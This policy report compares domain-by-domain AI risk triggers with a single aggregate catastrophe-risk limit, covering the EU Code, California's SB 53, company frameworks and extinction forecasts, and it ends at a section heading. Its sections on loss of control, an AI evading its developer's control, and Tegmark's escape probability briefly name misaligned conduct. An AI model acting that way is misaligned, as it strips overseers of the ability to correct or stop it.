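# Why AI regulators set separate risk triggers instead of one overall risk number

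## What are separate triggers, and what would a single risk number be?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, used in chatbots, coding tools and software agents. Governments and the companies that build these models have written rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special handling. Most of these rules treat each category of danger, or *domain*, separately. A developer typically runs separate checks for whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether it could carry out a cyberattack, and whether it could escape its operators' control. A *separate trigger* is a condition for one domain that, once a model meets it, requires extra safeguards, closer scrutiny or a halt.

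Regulators could in principle set an overall limit instead, stated as an *aggregate risk number*. This is a single figure for the probability, or the expected harm, of catastrophe from all domains together over a stated period. For example, a government might declare that advanced AI may add no more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an event that kills a million people, whatever the cause. None of the main AI rules contains such a limit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers also decide whether to accept each risk individually, and that any method for adding the risks up is "often absent or left implicit".

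### Risk and the three kinds of threshold

Safety engineers define *risk* as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. If a plant has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 500 people, its expected harm is half a death a year. Likelihood depends on more than the technology itself. An AI model that can explain how to grow a pathogen poses little risk on a locked computer in a laboratory, but much more as a free download.

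*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit. A *compute threshold* is a limit on the number of operations used to train a model, and rule-makers use it to decide which models a rule covers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A *capability threshold* is a limit on what a model can do, used as a stand-in for risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, offers the example of a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A *risk threshold* states the likelihood and severity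 of harm directly. A hypothetical example is that no model may raise the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic with over 10,000 deaths by more than one in 100,000.

Training operations are simple to count, but the Frontier Model Forum calls them an imperfect proxy. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computation, and a very large model may have only harmless skills. Risk thresholds are the most directly tied to what people care about, but someone has to estimate the risk. Capability thresholds fall between these two and have become the most common kind in company policies.

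To work out the risk from a capability, a developer needs a *risk model*, which sets out the steps from what the AI can do to the eventual harm, with probabilities where they can be estimated. Ziosi and colleagues sketch one for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In their example, a moderately equipped gang uses AI to collect the e-mail addresses of small firms, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. Each step takes less skill and time than before, so attacks come more often, more of them succeed, and losses grow. The important quantity at each step is *uplift*, how much the AI adds to what the gang could do without it.

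Capability thresholds don't explicitly include this chain, but they probably still rely on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, treats each capability threshold as an implicit risk tolerance. That seems right, because whoever decides that a certain skill calls for stronger safeguards has made a guess about the risk below and above the threshold.

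### Two choices that people often run together

Whatever a limit measures, regulators can apply it to each domain separately or to the sum of them.

| | Applies to each domain | Applies to all domains together |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit on capability** | Stronger safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen | Stronger safeguards once a model passes a set score on a broad test of general ability |
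| **Limit on risk** | At most a set yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack with AI's help | At most a set yearly chance of AI catastrophe from any cause |

Current practice is mostly at top left, and a limit on the aggregate risk number belongs at bottom right. Someone can argue for risk thresholds without arguing for a single number. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks each company to state the most risk it will accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity, and this proposal belongs at bottom left.

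A capability limit across domains (the top right cell) has to rest on some index of general ability, because skill at virology and skill at hacking have no common unit. A compute threshold is a cruder version of the same idea. Risks do have common units, such as deaths per year, at least where the harm is physical. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI could also cause economic losses and damage public trust and individual rights, which may not fit on any shared scale.

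### What an aggregate number looks like where one exists

The figure that writers on AI quote most comes from aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit applies to each type of failure, but it was derived from a limit on all of them together, according to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In the 1960s, British regulators certifying the Concorde airliner took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those to failures in the aircraft's systems. They concluded that the combined probability of all catastrophic system failures should stay below one in 10 million per flight-hour. They then divided this total among an assumed hundred types of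 failure, because checking the sum directly was too laborious. The FAA adds that these values are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Nuclear regulators measure risk per year. British regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

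Rocket launches are a plainer case because the regulator moved from separate limits to a combined one. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) concerns expected casualties among the public, meaning the average number of people hurt or killed per launch if the launch were repeated many times. Operators of expendable rockets previously faced a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic release and distant blast. The new rule replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three combined. An aggregate limit can evidently be quite coarse and still determine which launches pass. The FAA deliberately wrote this one with one significant figure, to match the uncertainty in the calculations, so a launch with an estimate of 149 in a million still passes.

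A single expected value doesn't distinguish a likelier, smaller disaster from a rarer, larger one, a difference that matters a great deal for catastrophes. For example, a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-10-million yearly chance of 10 million deaths both come to one expected death a year. Safety engineers show the difference with a *frequency and fatalities curve*, or F/N curve, which plots a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and F(N), the number of accidents per year that kill N or more people, on the vertical axis.

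Suppose a plant can have three kinds of accident. One kills a single person and happens once in 10 years, one kills 10 people once in 100 years, and one kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 years. Adding up the frequencies of every accident at least as deadly as N gives:

- F(1) = 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.00001 = 0.11001 per year
- F(10) = 0.01 + 0.00001 = 0.01001 per year
- F(1,000) = 0.00001 per year

Summing F(N) over every whole number N from 1 to 1,000 gives the expected number of deaths, here 0.21 a year, so the curve contains this single figure along with much other information.

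A regulator can then draw a limit line, F(N) = C/Nᵃ, where C sets the overall strictness and a sets the extra aversion to large disasters. An accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare if a = 1, and a hundred times as rare if a = 2. The steeper line reflects a common attitude. *Societal fatality risk levels*, a Charles Sturt University teaching page, notes that people accept that individuals come to harm every day but are more concerned when many are harmed at once.

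Limits on the risk to any one person cannot distinguish scattered deaths from a single disaster that kills many people. If each of 60 million people faces a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, the country may lose about 60 people every year in scattered accidents, or it may face a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing everyone. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the advice from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites with major accident hazards, therefore has separate diagrams for an individual's yearly risk of death and for risk to society.

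### Scope, period, place and baseline

Saying that the risk of AI catastrophe is 1 percent means very little without a stated period and scope. If the risk is 1 percent a year and the years are independent, the chance over a decade is about 9.6 percent. Similarly, a limit applied to each country separately permits more total risk than the same limit applied to the whole world, and a limit applied to each company's models permits more than the same limit applied to all companies' models combined.

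A single risk number counts only the harms within its scope. Under the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, the current US launch regulation, the collective limit covers the three named hazards, and for an orbital launch it applies from liftoff until the vehicle reaches orbit. Officials judge any other hazard case by case. During the 2016 rulemaking, the engineering firm ACTA objected that a spacecraft that failed in orbit and later fell uncontrolled would be left out of every risk calculation. The FAA agreed, but replied that the law let it license only deliberate reentries.

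The baseline is the most contested of the four. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines *marginal risk* as the difference a model makes relative to some baseline, and *absolute risk* as the whole amount. Either figure can cover one domain or all of them, so absolute risk is not the same as the sum over domains, which is this report's other sense of a total. Koessler and colleagues recommend marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, as with cyberattack. They would state the increase as an amount rather than a percentage, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more deaths from sharks. For a danger that AI creates, such as a system that acts against its operators, there is no earlier level to subtract.

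Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate, but the result depends on which baseline the assessor subtracts. Williams and colleagues list several baselines in use: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Suppose a rule allows each new model to add up to 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack, compared with the most dangerous model already on the market. If ten models in a row each add 0.1 points, they all pass, but the yearly chance rises by a full percentage point.

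*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this pattern, in which each model looks incrementally safe while the accumulated risk becomes unacceptable, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises particular concern about models whose weights anyone can download, because developers cannot withdraw them as they can closed models. An earlier, fixed baseline avoids the drift, but it compares each model with conditions that no longer exist.

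### Four reasons, and four senses of coherence

Defenders of separate triggers give four reasons. First, nobody can credibly estimate the total probability of catastrophe, because the history is short and the ways of failing are new. Second, tests in one domain are easier to run and interpret than an assessment of everything at once. Third, specialists in domains such as virology or computer security are best placed to judge what is dangerous in their own domain. Fourth, regulators can check a separate trigger more easily than an overall estimate. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (a summary of expert talks, with the same main title as the paper by Koessler and colleagues) makes a similar point, that thresholds are useful when someone can assess a model against them, and that governments as well as developers can test capabilities.

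Some of this reasoning is more about what a limit measures than about whether limits can be combined. The Frontier Model Forum cites missing historical data and unfamiliar failures to explain why companies measure capability instead of risk. Those problems would make it hard to estimate even biological risk alone, so they do not by themselves show that a regulator with usable estimates for biology and for cyberattack should decline to add them.

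Separate triggers may lose coherence, which can mean four things. One is a *bounded total*, which a set of triggers has if meeting every separate limit keeps the sum of the risks below a known level. An aggregate limit caps that sum directly, but only for the risks it covers and only as far as the estimate is sound.

*Full coverage* means that every serious danger has a trigger, including dangers that combine skills from two areas. Coverage would have a gap if a model could trick a DNA supplier's ordering system into shipping something the supplier should not send, but was too weak at hacking to set off the cyberattack trigger and too weak at biology to set off the biological one.

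*Equal strictness* means that triggers in different domains are set at the same level of risk, or differ for a stated reason. If the cyberattack trigger fires at ten expected deaths a year and the biological one at a thousand, the difference needs explaining, though there may be a good reason for it. Participants in the OECD discussion warned against a uniform standard where the evidence differs, since cybercrime is an established problem and autonomous AI is a newer one.

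A trigger has *fidelity to risk* if it fires when risk is high and doesn't fire when risk is low. Compute thresholds do badly when a small model is dangerous or a large one is harmless. Capability thresholds do better, but they may not account for who has access to a model or how well potential victims can defend themselves. An aggregate risk number is not automatically better. If the estimate behind it is wrong by a factor of 100, a limit on it will also fire at the wrong time.

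## What do current AI rules and company policies use?

As of December 2026, the two sets of rules that matter most for this question are a European Union code of practice and a California statute. Both leave companies to write their own triggers, so most of the detail about what makes a model too dangerous is in the companies' own documents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027.

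### The EU Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its chapter on safety and security covers models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that signs must write a *framework* explaining how it will assess these risks and decide which are acceptable, and send it to the AI Office, the EU body that assesses compliance.

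The company starts by listing the risks, which always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe and do. The company must then look for other risks its model could pose. The Code suggests many areas to consider, including major accidents, harm to democratic processes and concentration of power.

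For each risk on the list, the company gathers outside evidence, tests the model and builds a risk model. Measure 3.4 then requires it to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate need not be a number, so it may not be enough to apply a risk threshold. The company may report a score such as "moderate", a position on a grid (such as unlikely but high impact), or a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. An assessor could add up numerical ranges from different domains, provided no event is counted twice, but could not add up scores such as "moderate".

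Measure 4.1 governs how a company decides what risk is acceptable. For each risk, the company must define *systemic risk tiers*, which are levels with safeguards attached. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached so far. A company may also build in risk estimates or the model's *propensities* (how it tends to behave, as opposed to what it is able to do), so the Code requires capability thresholds but only permits risk thresholds. A company may use another kind of criterion only if the risk is outside the four named ones and tiers don't suit it.

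Suppose a company sets three tiers for biological weapons. A model reaches tier 1 if it helps trained biologists work faster, tier 2 if it can guide a science graduate through making a known pathogen, and tier 3 if it can guide someone with no training. Each tier needs a test, such as measuring the share of volunteers who complete a set of laboratory steps with the model's help. If the company's new model reaches tier 2, the framework must describe the safeguards for that tier. The framework must also include a tier the model has not reached, and tier 3 meets that requirement. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that goes beyond tier 2.

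None of these tiers includes a probability of harm. The Code's glossary defines a tier as corresponding to a certain level of risk, and the company must consider its estimate from Measure 3.4 when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. But the company can do this without stating how likely an attack would be at tier 2 with the safeguards in place.

The company must also leave a safety margin for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people find ways around. If the risks are still not acceptable, the company must not go ahead. It has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

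### The requirement about overall risk

Measure 4.1 also contains the closest thing to an aggregate limit in either set of rules. The company must explain how its tiers ensure that each identified risk "and the overall systemic risk are acceptable". It applies its criteria to each risk and then has to judge the overall risk, but the drafters did not define overall risk, specify how much is acceptable or explain how to combine the separate judgments.

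Companies could read this in very different ways. One might put a number on each risk and add the numbers. Another might argue that the model is acceptable overall because each risk is acceptable, which doesn't follow, since ten tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable total. Both companies would have offered a justification, and the AI Office would have to decide whether each was good enough with little guidance from the text.

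The drafters evidently knew that domains interact, because they listed the ability to trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions among the features that can make a risk systemic. For example, an AI-assisted cyberattack on a high-security laboratory might release a pathogen. Under Measure 4.1, the company decides whether to count such an event under cyberattack, under biology, or only in the overall judgment.

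The Code guards more firmly against drifting baselines, in which each model looks only slightly riskier than the last. A company may skip some of its duties, such as external testing, if a model is no more dangerous than a *safe reference model*. Companies make this comparison, too, one risk at a time. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different route to harm, and its scores on the relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible differences or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared. A company therefore can't exempt a chain of models by comparing each with its exempt predecessor.

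### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in 2026, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law rests on one definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces in full. A *catastrophic risk* is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

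- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition sets a minimum severity but no probability. Lawyers could argue about whether a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of such an event is "material", and the statute contains no figure that would settle the question. An incident that injures 51 people and a pandemic that kills millions both count as catastrophes under the law, so a developer has no statutory reason to set a stricter trigger for the pandemic.

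The law uses the same harm floor for every route, so a death counts the same whether a weapon or a runaway model causes it. This meets a small part of what equal strictness requires. Equal strictness also depends on how likely the harm is, and two companies could accept the same floor while tolerating very different chances of crossing it.

The single-incident condition excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If AI agents carried out 1,000 unrelated thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would reach the floor. A court might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but that would be harder for crimes linked only by the model.

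SB 53 also sets a baseline for risk. Developers need not count the risk from information that a model provides if the same information is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). This marginal-risk rule compares the model with sources such as libraries and websites, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot already gives out the same instructions.

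The legislature expected parts of the law to go out of date. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. This annual review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk.

### How the two lists of dangers differ

The EU Code and SB 53 overlap on the most familiar domains, but they draw the boundaries differently.

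| Danger | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **CBRN** | Attacks and accidents | Expert-level help with a weapon |
| **Cyberattack** | Large-scale attacks, including those by people whom AI has helped | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| **Loss of control** | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades its developer's or user's control and contributes to harm above the floor |
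| **Manipulation of populations or leaders** | Named as a risk | No route of its own |
| **Theft, extortion or violence by an AI acting alone** | Not named, but the company's own search may find it | Named as a route |
| **Anything else** | The company must look for it | Outside the definition |

The most surprising gap is in the cyberattack row. The ransomware gang's attacks, if large and sophisticated enough, would fall under the EU's cyber category, which includes making attacks easier for malicious people. They probably would not qualify under SB 53, however much damage they did, because the gang is supervising the model. The California legislature may have wanted to leave such cases to ordinary criminal law, but a developer that based its cyber trigger only on SB 53 could miss one of the most plausible ways for AI to cause a billion dollars of damage.

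The EU list comes closer to full coverage because it is open-ended. But a duty to look for further risks is only as effective as the search, and a company has some reason not to find many, because each new risk brings more tests, another estimate and another set of criteria.

### New York and Illinois

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act differ little from California's law on this point. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. Like California, Illinois applies its law to models above 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on January 1, 2027.

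Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement does not begin until January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The auditor assesses compliance. If the law lets developers choose their own thresholds, as California's does, an auditor could confirm that a company had kept to its biological trigger without judging whether the trigger was strict enough.

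Beyond these states too, a list of harms is close to a standard feature of frontier AI law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares US state bills with rules abroad and finds that they repeatedly require developers to write a safety framework for "a set of severe harms".

### Who sets the triggers

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches, among other things, "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer sets these thresholds itself. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The developer must comply with its framework. It may change the framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

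The EU gives companies less freedom over the form of their triggers. The triggers must be measurable and refer to capabilities for the four named risks, and the company must justify them to the AI Office. But the company still chooses where each tier begins and which safeguards go with it, so two companies could put the same biological capability in different tiers and both meet the EU's requirements on form.

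There is a serious argument for this arrangement. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices because they have much of the technical expertise, and government bodies verify what the companies claim. The evidence companies disclose can inform stricter rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, likewise argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

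This argument supports letting companies go first, but it is weaker if they keep their risk tolerances vague, because a government learns less from a trigger when it can't tell what level of risk the trigger represents.

### What the companies have written

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, a meeting of governments and developers. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent.

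All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, numerical or otherwise. So although the companies used separate limits instead of a doubtful total, many of those limits were unclear too. Companies that sign the EU Code take on a stricter duty, because it requires their risk tiers to be measurable.

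The frameworks also tended to focus on categories the companies had fixed in advance, such as CBRN and cyberattack. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. Many frameworks listed loss of control, but their plans for it were much less developed and typically described open research questions rather than safeguards. This makes it hard to be equally strict across domains, even if every domain has a trigger. Crossing a biological threshold might lead to specific restrictions on who can use a model, while crossing a loss-of-control threshold might lead mainly to more research.

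Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. Most also kept a good deal of discretion, using phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as important as pausing development. Outsiders can learn from such a trigger when a company will start considering a halt, but not whether it will halt.

The researchers scored written commitments, not actual behavior, and looked for the presence of a commitment more than its quality. A low score on risk tolerance means that outsiders can't see how much risk a company accepts, not that the company accepts a lot. The benchmark was also demanding, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods.

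The researchers partly answered this last point by calculating what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall at the time. But in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting tolerances, it would score only 39 percent, the lowest of the study's four areas. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can borrow good governance from other industries, while methods for analyzing frontier AI risk are still being developed.

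Companies also revise their frameworks. The researchers found that some had made commitments weaker or less specific in later versions without clearly justifying it, and that outsiders struggle to tell legitimate adaptation from backsliding when a company publishes no record of its changes. California's 30-day rule and the EU's changelog requirement address this by making it harder for a company to loosen a trigger quietly, though they don't prevent it from doing so.

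### Proposals for governments to set the limits

Three developments in autumn 2026 could alter who writes the triggers.

The White House accord changes the least. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, and Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the administration was considering making the framework binding.

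The accord now has a timetable. Six companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to a December 6 report (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Those standards could in principle include common triggers. Until the standards appear, auditors can mainly check companies against the companies' own limits.

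California's plans would be a larger change. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The recommendations are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

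State-set standards would stop companies from choosing their own thresholds and could make triggers equally strict across companies. They would not necessarily make triggers equally strict across domains or limit total risk. The most specific limit among the main proposals is a separate, government-set trigger for a single domain. It would give the state the power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

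The British proposal comes closest to addressing how much risk is acceptable. The UK has no legislation for frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The first is that the UK has no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The committee concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

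A Commons committee can only make recommendations, so this changes nothing by itself. If ministers accepted the principle, they would have to say publicly how much risk is tolerable, which neither the EU Code nor SB 53 requires of any government. They could still do so separately for each domain.

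## Can the total probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated credibly?

Defenders of separate triggers argue mainly that nobody can estimate the total probability of an AI catastrophe. Critics point to industries that must show their risks are small before they operate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wants AI developers to meet the same requirement.

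### The case for a maximum probability

In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell reasons from nuclear power. He says that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in 10 million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He also testified in December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that he said people would accept a chance closer to one in 100 million per year, and that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids.

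Company leaders' estimates are far higher. Whitworth lists 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 percent from Musk and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell put the figure at 10 million in a Munich talk. The figures probably differ because the estimates don't specify a time period. A 10 percent chance in a single year is 10 million times the limit of one in 100 million. Spread over a century, it is about 0.1 percent a year, or 100,000 times the limit.

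A regulator doesn't need a precise estimate to reject a risk that looks 100,000 times too high. Even if the estimate overstated the risk by a factor of 1,000, the risk would still be 100 times too high.

Russell's limit is also much looser than the limit line described earlier would require. On that line, with no extra aversion to large disasters, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. If the limit for a meltdown that would kill 1,000 people is one in 10 million a year, an event that would kill all eight billion people must be rarer than one in 80 trillion a year.

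Russell also answers the objection that nobody can calculate the total probability of catastrophe. In *AI* (2024), a talk to safety researchers, he argued that companies say they can't make high-confidence statements about safety, but they chose a technology that makes such statements impossible. He compared them to aircraft makers who breed giant birds to carry passengers, then lobby against the aviation regulator when it asks for proof that the birds won't eat anyone. In a statement to the US Senate, he put the burden on developers to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. On this view, if the total risk is unknown, regulators should withhold permission rather than drop the requirement.

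Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has asked companies to calculate a related number. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with three students, defines the *Compton constant* as the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, who is said to have approved the first nuclear test after considering the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes Tegmark as saying it's "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'" and gives his own estimate as 90 percent. He hopes a figure calculated by several companies would create political pressure for safety measures.

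The precedent is questionable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calls the story apocryphal and gives Compton's figure as less than three in 100,000. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian article about the same paper, gives it as slightly less than one in three million, about 90 times lower.

Tegmark's constant also covers only one attempt at control. If each new system has the same independent chance p of escaping, the chance of still being in control after n systems is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1 percent, that chance falls to about 37 percent after 100 systems. A limit on the constant therefore limits the risk over a decade only if someone also limits how many new systems developers build.

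Both proposals cover less than an aggregate risk number would. Tegmark's covers a single domain, loss of control. Russell's covers every route but only one outcome, so an AI-assisted pandemic that killed 100 million people would fall outside it. Russell also supports separate limits. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he said that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". In his 2024 talk, he recommended *red lines*, specific forbidden behaviors such as breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons, because "safe" is too general to define. He similarly said in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that safety is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define for AI.

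### What forecasters and researchers estimate

The most careful attempt to get an estimate from informed people is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results. The institute recruited 89 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear war and other threats. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their numbers. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organizers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

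The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.1 percent chance of causing one by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 12 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38 percent and 3 percent. Months of argument, with money at stake, did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

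The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, used a much lighter method. It collected answers in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, with randomly chosen groups answering different versions of the question. One group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 percent. Another group estimated the chance that this happens because humans are unable to control AI, and its median was 10 percent.

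The two medians contradict each other, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Each group saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but a change of wording that should have lowered the answer doubled it. Estimates this sensitive to wording are too unreliable to use for enforcing a limit.

| Who made the estimate | Event | Probability |
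|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers in the survey, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% (median) |
| A different group in the same survey, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | AI causes extinction within a decade | Over 10% |

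*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports the estimate from Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend. Some company leaders give higher estimates. In Gardels, *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says their estimates of the chance of extinction range from 10 to 50 percent. The top of that range is about 130 times the superforecasters' median, and the estimates don't share a deadline.

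Forecasting track records have not settled the disagreement. In 2025, once the answers to the tournament's short-term questions were known, the institute compared participants' accuracy. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and people with better short-term records were neither more nor less worried about extinction. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the AI experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two companies did so in July of that year.

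The tournament's estimates of catastrophe may be too low, since people who expected slow AI progress had less reason to expect a disaster soon. But risk depends on more than capability, and a forecaster who misjudged AI's progress in mathematics could still be right about how well societies defend themselves. It is clearer that a good general forecasting record doesn't qualify anyone to estimate the total probability of catastrophe.

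### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

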